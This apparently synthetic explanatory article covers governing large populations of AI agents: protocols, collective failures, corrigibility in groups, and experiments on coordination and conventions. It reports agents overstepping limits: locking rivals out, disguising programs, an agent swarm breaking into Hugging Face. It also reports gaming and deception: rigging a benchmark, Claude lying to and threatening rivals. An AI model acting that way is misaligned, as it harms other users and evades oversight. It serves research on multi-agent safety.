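# Governing large populations of autonomous AI agents

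## What does governing a population of AI agents add to connecting them?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one, using tools such as web browsers, databases or payment services. Its principal is the person, organisation or other agent it acts for. An agent may pass part of its work to a second agent, which may pass part to a third. The sequence of authorisations linking them is called a delegation chain. For example, when a traveller asks an assistant to arrange a trip to Lisbon, the assistant may engage a hotel's agent, which may engage another agent to handle payments.

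A population consists of many agents whose actions affect one another. The agents may have one owner or many, and they need not exchange messages. A swarm is a population, usually with a single owner, whose agents work on the same or related tasks. Governing a population means making, monitoring, enforcing and revising the rules under which it acts. Protocols are technical standards that cover only how agents find one another, exchange messages or use tools.

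### The two main protocols

The best-known protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) treats them as complementary layers of one stack, in which MCP connects agents to their tools and A2A connects agents to each other.

MCP has three parts, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls host, client and server. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program with a language model inside. The host creates a client for each outside service it needs, and each client connects to exactly one server. The server is the program that provides the service, such as access to a company database or a calendar.

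A client can begin by requesting a list of what the server supports, a step that became optional in the July 2026 version. When the user or the model calls for an action, the host passes it to the client, which sends the server a request with a tool's name and arguments, such as a tool called "search" and the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request includes its protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer without a record of earlier exchanges. If the server needs more input, such as the user's confirmation, it returns a notice, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached. The result then goes back to the host. The host handles consent and security policy, and it keeps the full conversation from the servers.

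A2A assumes that the remote agent's internal workings are hidden from the client. Ghumare (2026) follows a delegation from start to finish in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. The remote agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in. A client, which may itself be an agent, reads the card and sends a message. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task, the protocol's unit of work, with its own identifier. The task passes through states such as "submitted" and "working", may pause for further input or authorisation, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

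While the remote agent works, the client can check the task's state at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or register an address where the remote agent can send them. The client can also request cancellation, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires only that the remote agent attempt it. The output is an artifact, such as a document. The client never sees the remote agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The remote agent often calls MCP servers to do the work, so a single delegation can involve both protocols.

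MCP and A2A had both become widely available by late 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July version as the fifth release of the MCP specification and says the developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) says more than 150 organisations back A2A and describes deployments such as Huawei's, where the phone assistant Celia hands long-running tasks to agents inside other apps.

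These figures come from the protocols' own backers. Download counts include repeated downloads by automated systems, and an organisation can back a standard without using it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, gives a much lower figure for use, 5 of 22 AI firms.

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted both protocols since August 2026. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the foundation says it has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 since December 2025. It describes its role as neutral governance, but it governs only the specification: who decides on a new version, how long old features remain valid, and where members debate breaking changes. It does not govern what agents do with valid messages. The newsletter essay *Ungovernable By Definition* traces this to the way the protocols spread. Anthropic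 and Google attached no licence requirement, certification or governance obligation to them, which made adoption easy but left neither company with authority over how adopters use them.

### A clinic with 100 appointments

A hypothetical example shows what working connections leave unresolved. A clinic releases 100 appointments at eight in the morning, and 1,000 patients have each told a booking assistant to get one. The clinic's reception agent accepts A2A messages and reads the calendar through MCP. Every assistant finds the Agent Card and sends a correct request once a second until it succeeds. The reception agent can process only 50 requests a second, so each second it picks 50 at random and drops the rest.

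After about two seconds, the appointments have gone to the patients whose assistants happened to get through. The other 900 assistants keep asking in case someone cancels, sending 54,000 requests a minute for appointments that are already taken. A patient who wants to cancel, which would free a slot, now has about a one in eighteen chance of getting through on each attempt. Every message was valid, and the assistants never exchanged messages with one another. They still form a population because each one's requests crowd out the others'.

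Neither protocol contains a rule for who should get a slot. Such a rule could allocate slots by medical urgency, waiting time, lottery or price. In the example, nobody had chosen a rule, so chance determined who got a slot.

There is also no rule for how often an assistant may request an appointment. If one assistant doubles its rate to two requests a second, its chance of getting an appointment rises from 10% to about 19%, while the total load grows by 0.1%. Every patient would therefore want an assistant that does this. But if all 1,000 assistants double their rate, each assistant's chance falls back to 10% and the reception agent receives 2,000 requests a second.

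The clinic pays for the extra computing capacity, and patients who cannot get through lose time. The booking system is a commons, a shared resource that gets worse for everyone when some people misuse it. A2A has operations for sending messages, for reading, listing and cancelling tasks, and for receiving updates, but none for contesting a result, so a patient with an urgent medical problem who ends up without an appointment cannot appeal through the protocol.

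*Levels of Agentic Coordination* (Chopra, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which two million agents follow the same excellent plan at ten o'clock and crash a concert ticket site. Chopra argues that direct messages between agents do not prevent such a "digital stampede", because thousands of well-coordinated groups still arrive at the same best moment. He proposes a further protocol that would pass faint signals about the crowd from one agent's contacts to the next, so that some groups choose another day. At the clinic, this could spread the requests over the morning and keep them from overwhelming the reception agent, but it could not add appointments. However well informed the assistants are, 900 patients would still go without an appointment, and someone has to be accountable for which patients those are.

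### The tasks of governance

The clinic's problems correspond to seven tasks. The protocols help with some of these tasks, mostly by supplying information that a person or organisation with authority could use.

| Task of governance | The decision at the clinic | What MCP and A2A supply |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating | Which 100 of the 1,000 patients get an appointment | A way to make a request and return a reply |
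| Setting rules | How often an assistant may ask, and whether it may hold two slots | Labels on MCP requests that let a gateway count them; the operator picks the limit |
| Identifying who is responsible | Which patient and which company stand behind an assistant | Optional signatures on A2A's Agent Cards |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone exceeds the limit, and how close the total load is to failure | Identifiers for each A2A task |
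| Sanctioning | What an assistant or its principal loses by breaking the rule | The option to reject a task |
| Resolving disputes | Who hears a patient who suspects a mistake | Error codes for technical faults |
| Revising the rules | Who changes the limit when it turns out too strict or too loose | A procedure for changing the specification |

A valid signature on an Agent Card proves only that nobody has altered the card since the key's holder signed it. As Ghumare points out, the client must still decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work. Monitoring has a similar limit. A request can cross from an A2A agent through a gateway to several MCP servers, and operators instrument each layer separately, so tracing even one delegation in full takes extra effort, and tracing a thousand takes more.

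A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what agents should do. A convention is a regularity that agents follow because the others follow it, such as all booking assistants waiting the full minute before they ask again. A sanction is a penalty imposed on an agent or its principal for breaking a rule, such as an hour's exclusion from the booking system. Collusion is coordination that benefits some agents or their principals while harming others, with or without an explicit agreement. For example, ten assistants might each grab a spare slot and pass the spares among themselves. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that turns individual actions into collective outcomes, such as a market, a court, a scientific journal or a waiting list.

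Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked five protocols, including MCP and A2A, for six things that a self-governing community of agents in a company would need: membership, deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail that allows events to be replayed. None of the five has a mechanism for voting or for preserving dissent, and they support deliberation only partially, if at all. The authors conclude that governance is a missing layer above the protocols, and that adding a feature to one of them would not supply it.

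Their list suits agents that must reach a decision together. The booking assistants have no joint decision to make, so the lack of a voting mechanism matters less there than the lack of a rule on allocation. The conclusion about layers holds up better. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) reaches it through a practical design for company systems that uses both protocols. The design uses A2A to carry negotiation and conflict resolution, neither of which the A2A specification defines as such. The paper describes MCP as "a context protocol, not a governance system", so the design itself had to supply the rule on what an agent may do.

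There is a reasonable case for leaving things this way, because a hospital, a stock exchange and a games company need different rules, and competitors can agree on a message format far more easily than on who should bear a loss. But every deployer then has to build the upper layer and make it hold across both protocols. Suppose a patient allows an assistant to book an appointment but not to disclose a diagnosis. The assistant delegates the booking over A2A to a scheduling agent, which then calls the clinic's calendar through MCP. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the central job as making the limits of the first step apply to the second. A2A lets a task pause for authorisation, and an agent in the middle of a chain can pass that request up towards its principal, but under the specification the pause itself grants no permission.

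### One owner or many

How hard these tasks are depends largely on who owns the agents. If the clinic owned all 1,000 assistants, it could give them a common queue, tell 900 of them to stop and bear the consequences of any overload itself. Allocation would become a scheduling problem inside one organisation, and the clinic alone would answer to the patients. It would still have to notice what the agents were doing and be able to halt them, which can't be taken for granted even when one organisation owns them all. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

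When agents have many owners, no one can instruct every agent. An assistant that holds back for the good of the clinic may lose its own patient the appointment, so the patient has a reason to prefer a pushier one. Rules then need either the owners' consent or an authority that can bind the owners. The clinic can enforce limits on how assistants deal with it, but it cannot change how they behave elsewhere or make their developers pay.

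In practice, large populations are likely to fall between these extremes, with many principals on a few platforms. According to *Ungovernable By Definition*, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched a platform for company agents in September 2026, and all three adopted MCP. The platforms run on different processors and are subject to different rules about where data may be stored. Alibaba's has its own central security and audit controls. Such a platform can govern the agents that run on it, and could, for example, slow down all its booking assistants at once. But when assistants from three platforms contact the same clinic, no common set of rules governs them, even though they share a message format.

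### When does a population become a society?

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose four properties that a population needs before it makes sense to study it as a society.

The first requirement is that each agent has individualised objectives, meaning it pursues its own interests, or its user's, even where they conflict with those of other agents or the whole system. These objectives can be the same for every agent, as when traders all want to maximise their own profit. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together do not meet the requirement, because their separate roles serve one collective goal.

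Lee and colleagues define rules and governance as shared constraints on what agents may do and what information they can see, a way to settle conflicts, and consequences for violations. Agents that meet on the open internet through improvised channels lack such governance, however often they interact. Autonomy means that the agents make most of the decisions themselves, though a user may give them a general goal. Trading algorithms that carry out fixed strategies do not meet this criterion, so any society they form is one of the firms that own them.

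The last property, scale and complexity, requires a large population whose sustained interactions produce patterns that cannot be explained by looking at its members individually. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few. Chatbots that serve billions of users also do not qualify, because they form no lasting relationships and do not influence one another over time.

Lee and colleagues claim that no existing system has all four. In their review, social simulations lack competing objectives. One by Piao and colleagues reached 10,000 agents, but the agents had cooperative goals and the designers set fixed rules. Market experiments give agents competing objectives but often include only two agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has a large enough population, but its public record does not show how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users steer them.

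The claim is weaker for Moltbook than for the simulations, because there it rests on a lack of evidence about autonomy and objectives rather than on evidence that they are absent. It also depends on the threshold one chooses. Lee and colleagues give no minimum size or degree of autonomy, allow that a society may need further properties, and list measuring all four as an open technical problem. Their definition is workable as a research programme, but it would mislead as a test of when governance becomes necessary, because it already includes rules. The thousand booking assistants have conflicting objectives but share no rules, so they are not a society in this sense, yet they still overload the clinic's system.

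Lee and colleagues suggest that if agents of well-resourced users keep taking scarce appointment slots, the platform provider can introduce allocation caps or priority queues. This only works if the provider has power over everyone who asks for a slot. The clinic can set rules for its own calendar, but it can't control what the 900 assistants do when they turn to the next clinic a second later.

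## Why can agents that each behave well produce bad results together?

The clinic's 1,000 booking assistants each worked as intended, but their combined requests caused the damage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

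Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to reach it. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they describe as requiring drivers to pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

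Agents with different goals are in conflict when they reach an outcome even though another available outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. An assistant can cause conflict without hostility, for example by reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The clinic's overload was also a conflict, because slower requests from everyone would have prevented it without losing any patient a chance.

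Collusion is the one failure in which agents cooperate too well, as when sellers' agents agree to keep prices high. A remedy for one failure can therefore worsen another. For example, a private channel that lets two delivery robots avoid a collision would also let two sellers' agents fix prices.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals differ from the outcome people want, so more capable agents could make matters worse. Experiments published in 2026 partly test this forecast.

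### Two agents that would each wait for approval

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let a human correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed that an agent can have a reason of its own to be corrigible if it is unsure what its user wants. Suppose an agent gives an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent asks a user who always judges correctly, the user approves the good action and blocks the bad one, so asking is worth 6 on average.

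Real users make mistakes, which makes asking them less useful. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the exact range in which an agent still asks, assuming its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If β measures how error-prone the human is, the agent waits for approval only when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, which is −0.5 to 0.5 when σ and β are both 1. Above that range, the agent is confident enough to act without asking.

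They then add a second agent. In their example, two countries each run an AI system that watches for cyberattacks, and both systems detect the same emergency. Each system can act immediately, wait for human approval or shut down. The table gives the payoffs, with system A's first.

| | B acts | B waits | B shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
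| **A shuts down** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B shuts down, A is in effect alone, and it waits because it gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. By that test, both systems are corrigible. If B waits, A also does best by waiting. But if B acts, A acts too, because it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. Either both systems wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each, and in neither case can one system gain by changing only its own choice. A booking assistant that checks with its patient before accepting a slot faces similar pressure, since another assistant that skips the check may take the slot first.

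Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has even one stable outcome in which an agent prefers not to wait, a condition that is easy to meet. With these payoffs, A expects to do better by acting only if it thinks the chance that B will act is above two thirds. The example shows that mutual suspicion can defeat corrigibility, but not how often it would.

The general result is that individually corrigible agents remain corrigible in a group of any size if the value of their actions together is the sum of the actions' separate values. The other agents' contributions are then the same whatever one agent does, so they don't affect the comparison between that agent's options.

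However, the result is fragile. Suppose an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4. This is within the range of −0.5 to 0.5, so it waits. But if the two agents' actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, and the other agent is certain to act, the first agent's action adds 0.55, so it goes ahead without asking.

This proof assumes idealised decision-makers with fixed beliefs, and most of it covers only two agents. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication or repeated dealings could make deference easier or harder to sustain.

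### Organisations of agents

The best evidence that language models can behave worse in a group than alone comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. The researchers gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan. The researchers based these on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a bank that increased its lending profits through discrimination. In the other two, a software team had to write a program whose business goal clashed with safety. One was a news recommender that gains views by promoting misinformation, and the other was a hospital system that saves money by leaving sepsis untreated.

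The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and worked together by email. In the software team, a project manager split the job into tickets, and the coding agents approved one another's work. An AI grader scored the business plans twice, once for business value and once for adherence to principles from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The software tasks didn't need an AI grader because the researchers could run each program and count the misinformation articles or missed sepsis cases.

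With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. Single agents refused more requests, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters who did not know which plans came from teams gave the teams' plans an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single agents' plans 0.72.

Shen and colleagues traced the gap to how the teams divided their work. An agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did that job without considering whether the plan was acceptable. Agents with a broader view raised concerns by email, but others ignored them and then dropped them from later messages. In the software team, one coding agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and a second deferred to it and approved the method, even though it had written a more balanced one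 itself. Changing the team's size, roles and lines of communication across 90 variants made little difference.

The results changed when the researchers repeated the tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated how much lower teams scored on ethics than single agents.

| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
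| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis settings, the gap nearly vanished. For news recommendation, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

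Whether agents that behave well alone will behave badly in a group depends on the model and the task, and a developer cannot predict it by testing one agent. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) points out that attackers can also cause this failure deliberately. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers split the work into pieces that looked harmless, so the agents carrying them out did not refuse.

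### When errors arrive together

Suppose each of 1,000 booking assistants has a 1% chance of misreading a date on any given day. They will make an average of ten wrong bookings a day whether or not their errors are connected, but the spread around that average depends heavily on how connected they are.

If the errors are independent, there are between 4 and 16 on most days and more than 25 less than once in 50,000 days, so a receptionist who can repair 25 bookings a day will cope. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is nothing to repair on 99 days out of 100, but all 1,000 bookings fail on the remaining day.

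Real populations fall between these extremes. For N agents with error rate p, where any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, the variance in the number of errors is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. With the clinic's numbers, the standard deviation is about 3 errors when ρ is 0 and about 32 when ρ is 0.1. Even a weak correlation matters among a thousand agents, because each agent's errors are correlated with those of 999 others.

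Agents that make the same mistakes are also worse at checking each other's work. Suppose an agent gets the date wrong in 1 of every 100 bookings. If a second agent reviews each booking and independently misses 1% of the errors, a wrong date gets through once in 10,000 bookings. If the reviewer is a copy that misreads the same dates, it misses every error, and a wrong date still gets through once in 100 bookings.

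Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases in which copies of one model made nearly the same choice from a huge range of options. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 named their branch (a separate line of changes to the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of using the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

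Duplicated names are harmless, but the same tendency caused problems in other tasks. When Anthropic asked for each agent in a swarm to build something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another in the same round.

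These agents shared a model and a prompt, and they started at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. The assistants in the clinic example would still have a lot in common if most patients used one of three popular products.

Anderson works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues. He extends the argument from mistakes to misconduct. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, many of OpenAI's agents took up the same forbidden behaviour. He infers that a feature of a shared environment, such as a piece of text in a company's common code, could lead every agent that encounters it to misbehave at about the same time. He recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family. He calls his reading of the incident somewhat speculative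 because many details were still unknown when he wrote in August.

### Competing for a scarce resource

Similar agents cause particular trouble when they all compete for something that only a few can have. Anthropic saw the clinic's problem in a real system when it asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In the single run for which Anthropic gives figures, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

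Economists have studied such problems since Brian Arthur described the El Farol bar, which has seats for only 60 of the 100 people deciding whether to go. Each person has a few rules of thumb for predicting attendance and uses whichever has worked best lately. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) explains that average attendance settles at 60 even with such simple rules, provided that people use different ones. Without that variety, everyone could predict a quiet night and all 100 would go.

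In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had commercial language models play the game in groups of three or four. With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by coin toss, the rate would have been 31.25%.

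The comparison with coin tosses is more informative than the one between large and small models, because Mori and Johnson gave the agents one-line personalities and did not keep the mix the same across model sizes. When three agents shared a resource with room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%, so a different mix of personalities could account for the 19-percentage-point gap between large and small models.

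A high overload rate also doesn't prove that the agents synchronised their requests. Three agents that each asked independently in 80% of rounds would overload a single place in about 90% of rounds. The optimists may have asked too often, which needs a different remedy from synchronised behaviour.

A companion paper from March 2026, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), separates some of these causes. Johnson had seven agents compete for between one and six places. He used very small, old language models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, to represent devices such as cars or hospital monitors that must decide locally without a connection.

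In each round, an agent's model predicts how many agents will ask for a place, based on the numbers from recent rounds. A separate program turns the prediction into a probability f that demand will fit the capacity. Each agent also has a disposition d between 0 and 1, and it asks with probability df + (1 − d)(1 − f). If f is 0.3, an agent with disposition 1 follows the prediction and asks 30% of the time, while one with disposition 0 does the opposite and asks 70% of the time. An agent gains a point if it asks when demand fits the capacity or stays out when it doesn't, and loses a point otherwise.

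Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent asks for a place with a fixed probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. The others add combinations of three features: different models, dispositions that change with experience, and a way for like-minded agents to form groups. He ran each of the three populations with different models 20 times at each capacity, for 500 rounds each time, and calculated the results for the other two.

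When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, the simple lottery overloaded the resource least, and identical models that learned from experience overloaded it most. When there were places for more than about half, populations of different models that learned from experience did best, with almost no overload. This change in ranking happened at a similar ratio of places to agents with 11 and 15 agents.

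With 15 agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points when there were six places, but raised it by about 9 when there were ten. Johnson attributes this to the size of the blocs. If seven agents move as one, demand can swing between zero and seven. If they split into two opposing groups of three with one agent left over, demand stays at three or four. This helps when places are scarce but leaves capacity unused when they are plentiful.

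The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. "Intelligence" here means variety, learning and grouping, and none of the five populations has a model that a current user would recognise as more capable than the rest. The simple lottery also has a built-in advantage, because its designer sets the probability from the true capacity, which the other agents never learn. The results do fit the older theory on one point, since identical agents did worst among those that learn.

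Johnson also reports that when there was only one place, some agents won 84% of rounds even though the system was overloaded 91.5% of the time. The scoring rule counts staying out of an overloaded system as a win, so most of those wins must have come from agents that guessed well and stayed out, which means they seldom got the resource.

He advises that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations use cheap, identical software that decides at random whether to ask for a charge. Someone would have to enforce this, because each owner would have a reason to cheat, as each patient at the clinic did. By the paper's scoring, a car that followed the lottery would win about 29% of rounds, while one that asked every time would win about 45%, as long as the other six complied.

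### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The agents in the queue interfered with one another unintentionally. Anthropic also tested what happens when one agent can succeed only if the others fail. Three copies of the same model each had to convert one shared program to a different programming language, and none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

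With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They locked one another out of the shared machine, automatically stopped one another's programs and disguised their own. Each agent was carrying out a legitimate instruction, and none of the three users had asked for sabotage.

The endings differed sharply between models. Anthropic counted a run as ending in force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all agreed to a solution. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or did not end. In many truces, the agents wrote apologies, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to step in.

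The rate of truces was high, but some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, began with one agent locking out the rest, and the truce came afterwards. Anthropic concludes that greater skill at carrying out tasks does not by itself make a model more cooperative, and can make forceful action faster.

Several Mythos 5 groups settled the matter with a contest over which programming language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. This ended the conflict, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and none of the three had chosen the procedure.

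### Facts that only one agent knows

Groups can also fail without any rivalry. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also held facts of its own that favoured the better one, so the group could choose well only if its members shared those facts and took them seriously.

Over 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would give it a majority 31% of the time, since a majority needs at least three of the four votes. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the models could do the reasoning. The groups failed because agents held back their own facts or did not press them against an apparent consensus.

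Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that telling agents to trust one another more would not solve this problem. An agent had to make between ten and fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect this only by noticing that its reports sometimes contradicted the others'. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. If agents believed everything their colleagues told them, they would share facts better but fall for more lies. People deal with this through reputation, courts and peer review, which punish those who mislead others and allow a lone witness to be heard. Anthropic notes that agents do not yet have equivalents.

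### Do newer models coordinate better?

Newer models clearly do better on several of these tests. Mythos 5 made peace, pooled information and resisted a liar better than earlier Claude models, and in two of three settings, teams of Opus 4.5 agents behaved almost as ethically as single agents. Hammond and colleagues expected agents with a shared goal to get better at pooling information, but they predicted no similar improvement for agents in conflict, so the truces are more surprising.

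It is uncertain how far that applies to agents with different owners. Anthropic tested its own models, and the three agents with conflicting instructions were copies of one another. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built from the same base model may reason about each other more easily. The copies also didn't represent rival companies that stood to lose money from a truce. A harder test would use agents from two firms bidding for the same contract.

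Some of the progress also comes from agents avoiding shared work. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and measured how many of their proposed changes were accepted into the shared program. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. In a swarm of 80, the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

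Groups do better where the work divides cleanly. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents that each searched an assigned section alone found 21. The forum group used about four times as much computing and could search more widely. Within the sections that both groups searched, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. The forum's main benefit was variety, as the agents specialised and only 12 flaws were found by both groups.

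Training an agent for one kind of group can also make it behave worse in another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them more likely to follow their peers in the Hugging Face break-in. In some of its training, Anthropic instead taught Claude to resist hostile agents. Claude then lied to other agents, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses. Anthropic blamed this training and separate training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it trained Opus 4.8 without either.

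## How do agents settle on conventions that nobody chose?

A convention forms because agents react to one another, whereas copies of one model make matching choices independently. For example, booking assistants might all come to label their requests urgent, even if no patient or developer asked them to, once those that omit the label start losing appointments to those that use it.

### The naming game

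In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game, which researchers had already used to study how people come to share a word. In the main version, 24 copies of one model chose among ten single-letter names.

At each step, a program draws two agents at random and shows each the letters in a random order. Each picks a letter without seeing the other's pick. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. Each agent then learns its partner's pick and keeps a record of its last five meetings, including both picks and the points.

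The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points. It mentions only one partner, so the agents have no information about a wider population. They get no reward for agreeing as a group.

Suppose the only letters are Q and M. An agent that plays Q with an agent playing M loses 50 points. After one failure, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B switched to their partner's letter 97% of the time. If the agent then plays M with another agent playing M, both gain 100 points. After one success, agents kept the winning letter 99% of the time. Each match on M therefore makes M a safer choice at the next meeting.

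With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by about round 15. If each round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the group's later work, that is about 360 meetings, or 30 per agent. Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on one letter in a similar number of rounds.

### A preference that appears only in a group

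Q and M are equally good names, and agents showed no meaningful bias between them before their first meeting, choosing M between 48.7% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the model. Yet populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in all 40 runs, and populations of Llama 2 agents did so in 36 of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations did so in 26 of 40, which is weaker evidence of a group bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

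Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to how agents respond to their first few meetings. A Llama 3.1 agent that played M while its partner played Q, then played Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. If the letters made no difference, an agent with the same history but the letters swapped would choose Q 85% of the time, but it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this one add up as agents meet, until M is so common that every agent does best by playing it.

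The model therefore leaned towards M all along, but a test of its first choice could not reveal this. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger populations. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, so they could measure how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history. They then ran the game from those probabilities without querying the model again.

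In tests of four models on eleven pairs of words, interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one where there had been none, or reverse it. All four models had nearly the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", but populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 favoured "his", while populations of the other two favoured "her".

Population size also mattered. When GPT-4o agents had to settle on either "White" or "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 60% with three agents to 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the result in a small population, but their effect averages out in a larger one, leaving the model's bias toward "African" to determine the result.

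The population size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With one pair of words, Llama 3.1 agents reversed their individual preference only in groups of six or more. With two other pairs, large Llama populations never agreed.

### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

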